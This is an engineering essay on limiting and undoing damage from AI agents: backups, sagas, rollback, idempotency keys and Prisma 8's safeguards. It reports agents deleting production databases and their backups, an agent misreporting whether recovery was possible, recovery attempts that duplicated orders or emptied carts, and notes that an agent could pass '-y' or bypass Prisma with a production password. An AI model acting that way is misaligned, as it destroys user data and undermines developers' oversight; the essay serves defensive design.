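Delayed deletion helps when nobody made a copy. The hosting company marks the data as deleted but keeps it for a while, as Railway now does for 48 hours. This works only if someone notices the mistake in time and the company handles the request as a deletion. It didn't help the Railway customer who ran `DROP SCHEMA CASCADE` inside a database.

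A backup is the last resort, so the agent's keys must not be able to delete it. PocketOS's key could delete both the data and its ordinary backups, and Madden mentions another agent that deleted a database on AWS along with its snapshots. Tianzhou also recommends checking how to restore the data before an agent gets access, and never relying on the agent to say whether recovery is possible, which Replit's agent got wrong.

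Even a perfect backup lacks the changes made after it was taken. If the web shop takes 240 orders a day, spread evenly, and makes a backup every 24 hours, an accident at a random time loses 120 orders on average and 240 at worst. Hourly backups would reduce this to five on average and ten at worst. Some databases also keep a log of every change, which can be used to restore the data to its state just before the accident.

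### Transactions and sagas

If an agent deletes old shopping carts inside a database transaction and the number of deleted rows looks wrong, it can roll the transaction back, but only before committing it. A rollback also can't undo a Stripe payment or an e-mail to a customer, because those happen outside the database.

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described sagas, a way to handle jobs that are too long or too spread out for a single transaction. If step *j* fails, the system runs the compensating steps for the earlier steps in reverse order, from *C*ⱼ₋₁ back to *C*₁.

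*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to groups of agents. In one example, agents book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the first flight. It keeps the booking numbers and cancellation rules outside the model, so it can still cancel after the model has lost track of them. The traveller doesn't get all the money back, because the flight is cancelled "with applicable fees", although the paper says that compensation returns the system to its original state.

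In March 2025, Chang and Geng gave four models scheduling puzzles about a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding, then introduced a late flight or a traffic jam. Claude 3.7's plan left a turkey in the oven with nobody at home, and DeepSeek R1 rescheduled a drive that had already happened. Chang and Geng say that only SagaLLM handled the traffic jam correctly, although their table shows GPT-o1 getting everyone to the wedding photos on time. The experiments didn't include any bookings, so they tested whether a system can keep track of a plan, which matters for sagas, but not whether it can undo a real action.

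Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, came closer by testing compensation on a PostgreSQL database. They put a program between the agent and the database. For each statement that changes data, it does the following in one transaction:

1. It saves the rows that the statement will change.
2. It runs the statement.
3. It records which rows the statement affected.

To undo the work, the program goes through the statements in reverse order, restoring old values and deleting new rows. It also restores the agent's local files and running programs, so that a report on the agent's computer doesn't describe database changes that no longer exist. The program rejects any change it can't undo.

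On 50 database tasks, this added just 3% to the completion time, but Guo and colleagues report only the time, not how often the restored data was correct. Their guarantee also assumes that nobody else changes the same data in the meantime.

### When undoing erases a colleague's work

In a real shop, somebody has usually changed the data since the agent's command, and undoing the command can erase their work. Suppose the agent lowers the price of a mug from $10 to $8 at 14:00, and a colleague corrects it to $12 at 14:20. If the developer restores the old price at 14:40, the mug goes back to $10 and the colleague's correction is lost. Restoring a snapshot of the whole database from 14:00 would be far worse, because it would also erase every order since then.

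*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to undo one change without undoing a later one. In each of 300 simulated cases, an agent changed part of its own set-up, such as its settings, tools or files, and a second, legitimate change followed.

| Method | Success when the second change was elsewhere | Success when it was in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore everything | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
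| Restore only what the first change affected | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Follow undo steps that a model wrote in advance | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

The zeros were inevitable, since restoring everything always removes the second change. The middle row is more useful because it shows that a narrow copy works very well until two people change the same thing. The narrow copy also did better than the model's undo steps, the method Sah and colleagues developed.

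After a database is wiped, a developer can restore the backup into a separate database and copy only the missing rows into the live one. This takes longer than replacing the live database, but it keeps the orders customers have placed since the accident.

### When rolling back repeats a payment

Rolling back the agent can cause the opposite problem, where an action happens twice. Suppose the web shop's agent refunds a customer $40 at 10:00. Its next step goes wrong, so the developer rewinds the conversation to 9:55. The refund still went through, but it is no longer in the agent's conversation, so the agent may well issue it again. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that an agent tends to write a slightly different request after a restore, which the outside service treats as new. Planarian reduces this risk by leaving the conversation intact and adding a note about the rollback.

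A crash can have the same effect. *Nexus* (2026), a paper on a system for running agents, describes an experiment with a six-stage task that saved a record to an outside service at each stage. The researchers stopped the agent after the service had saved the third record but before the agent could note the save. All 24 runs eventually produced the right output, but the service ended up with 174 records instead of the 144 needed (24 × 6). Checking only the output would have missed the 30 duplicates.

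The six runs without repeats used both a journal of completed stages and idempotency keys. An idempotency key is a label sent with a request. If the service receives the same label again, it returns the earlier result instead of acting again.

These keys expire. Stripe may remove them after 24 hours, according to *Machine-Checked Dual-Write Recovery from a Commit Log* (2026). If the shop's agent crashes on Friday evening and someone restarts it on Monday, the old key may no longer prevent a second refund. The service has to store keys for longer than the combined time of the outage, the wait for a person to respond and the catch-up afterward.

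The model also shouldn't be the one to choose the key. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after some of its changes had already taken effect. Nearly all of the cases they could confirm came from a simulated shopping service. In 30 of 143 cases, the agent did harm as it tried to recover:

- In 20 cases it repeated something, such as an order.
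- In four it deleted things that had nothing to do with the task. Three of these recoveries emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled earlier.
- In six it made a wrong new change, such as ordering the wrong product.

The rate is about one in four after adjusting for how the sample was chosen, with a 95% interval from 16% to 34%. More than half of cases came from one small model, gpt-oss-20b, so the rate may be lower for the best agents of late 2026.

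Trofimov and Novikov then had that model label its own operations in 17 cases. It did harm in six cases without the labels and still did harm in five when the system enforced them, largely because it gave a repeated operation a new label. Deriving the label from the content of the request would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 cases it would also have blocked necessary changes, such as putting a product back in the cart after a rejected order.

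The program that runs the agent should therefore create the key, save it where a rollback can't erase it and reuse it for any retry. If it isn't clear whether the refund went through, the program should check Stripe before retrying. Reversing a duplicate afterwards is a poor substitute because, as *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out, compensation can itself fail, cost money or repair only part of the damage.

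### How Prisma changed its commands

A toolmaker can also make destructive commands harder to run by mistake. Prisma 6.5 stopped offering to reset the database when it encountered a problem. Version 6.15 added the block on destructive commands from detected agents, but this didn't prevent the `migrate diff` accidents.

Version 8 goes further and has no reset command, according to Madden. It also has no shadow database, because it works out a migration by comparing two descriptions of the tables without connecting to any database. The mistake that wiped Wisp's data is therefore no longer possible with Prisma's own commands.

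When a developer updates a database with `db update`, Prisma 8 stops if the change would destroy data. It lists each destructive operation, such as dropping a particular column, and asks for consent. If no person is there to answer, it refuses and returns the list as an error. The older `--accept-data-loss` option accepted any data loss the command caused, while the new `-y` option accepts only the operations in the current plan. This is an improvement, and the list lets a person give informed consent, but an agent can also type `-y` without asking anyone.

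Prisma 8 also stores a marker in each database that records the version of its table layout. A migration won't run if the database isn't at the expected version. Madden says this stops a migration when `.env` contains the wrong address. But the marker, as Madden describes it, identifies only the version, so a migration meant for staging would presumably run on production if both were at the same version.

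Madden claims that the redesign makes these mistakes impossible "in the first place", but gives no test results with agents. Madden concedes in the same post that "no tool can physically stop a process that holds those keys" from connecting directly and running any command. An agent with the production password can skip Prisma and send `DROP TABLE` itself. Prisma 8 would report the changed layout only at the next check, after the data was gone.

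Prisma plans a service called the Migration Runner for databases that it hosts. The service would run migrations remotely, so neither the agent nor the developer would need the database password, and it would back up the database immediately before each migration. In July 2026 Madden described it as coming soon.

### An install, a test run and a schema comparison

The web shop's developer could run `npm install` in a container that holds the project but no keys and can connect only to the package registry. npm 12 blocks unapproved install scripts, but the package's code may still run when the agent first uses the package, so the tests should run in the container too. If the package turns out to be malicious, the developer deletes the whole container instead of uninstalling the package. The malware could still have read the shop's source code and sent it out through any connection the container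 allowed, and deleting the container wouldn't undo that.

For `npm test`, the developer could provide a throwaway database inside the container and a Stripe test key, and block every connection outside the container except to Stripe. The set-up code can then empty every table without deleting real data. But some shops have to test against a real service, such as a mail provider without a test mode. Once the developer allows that connection, a mistake can send messages to real customers, and the shop can't recall them, only send a follow-up.

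For `prisma migrate diff` in version 6, the agent could use a shadow database in a container and an account that can read production's table layout but can't change anything. If the agent then gave production's address as the shadow database's, as Wisp's agent did, Prisma's attempt to wipe it should fail because the account lacks permission. If someone had left the database owner's password in `.env`, the wipe would succeed, and the developer would need a backup that this password couldn't delete. With hourly backups and ten orders an hour, the shop would lose up to ten orders, plus any that customers couldn't place while the site was down.
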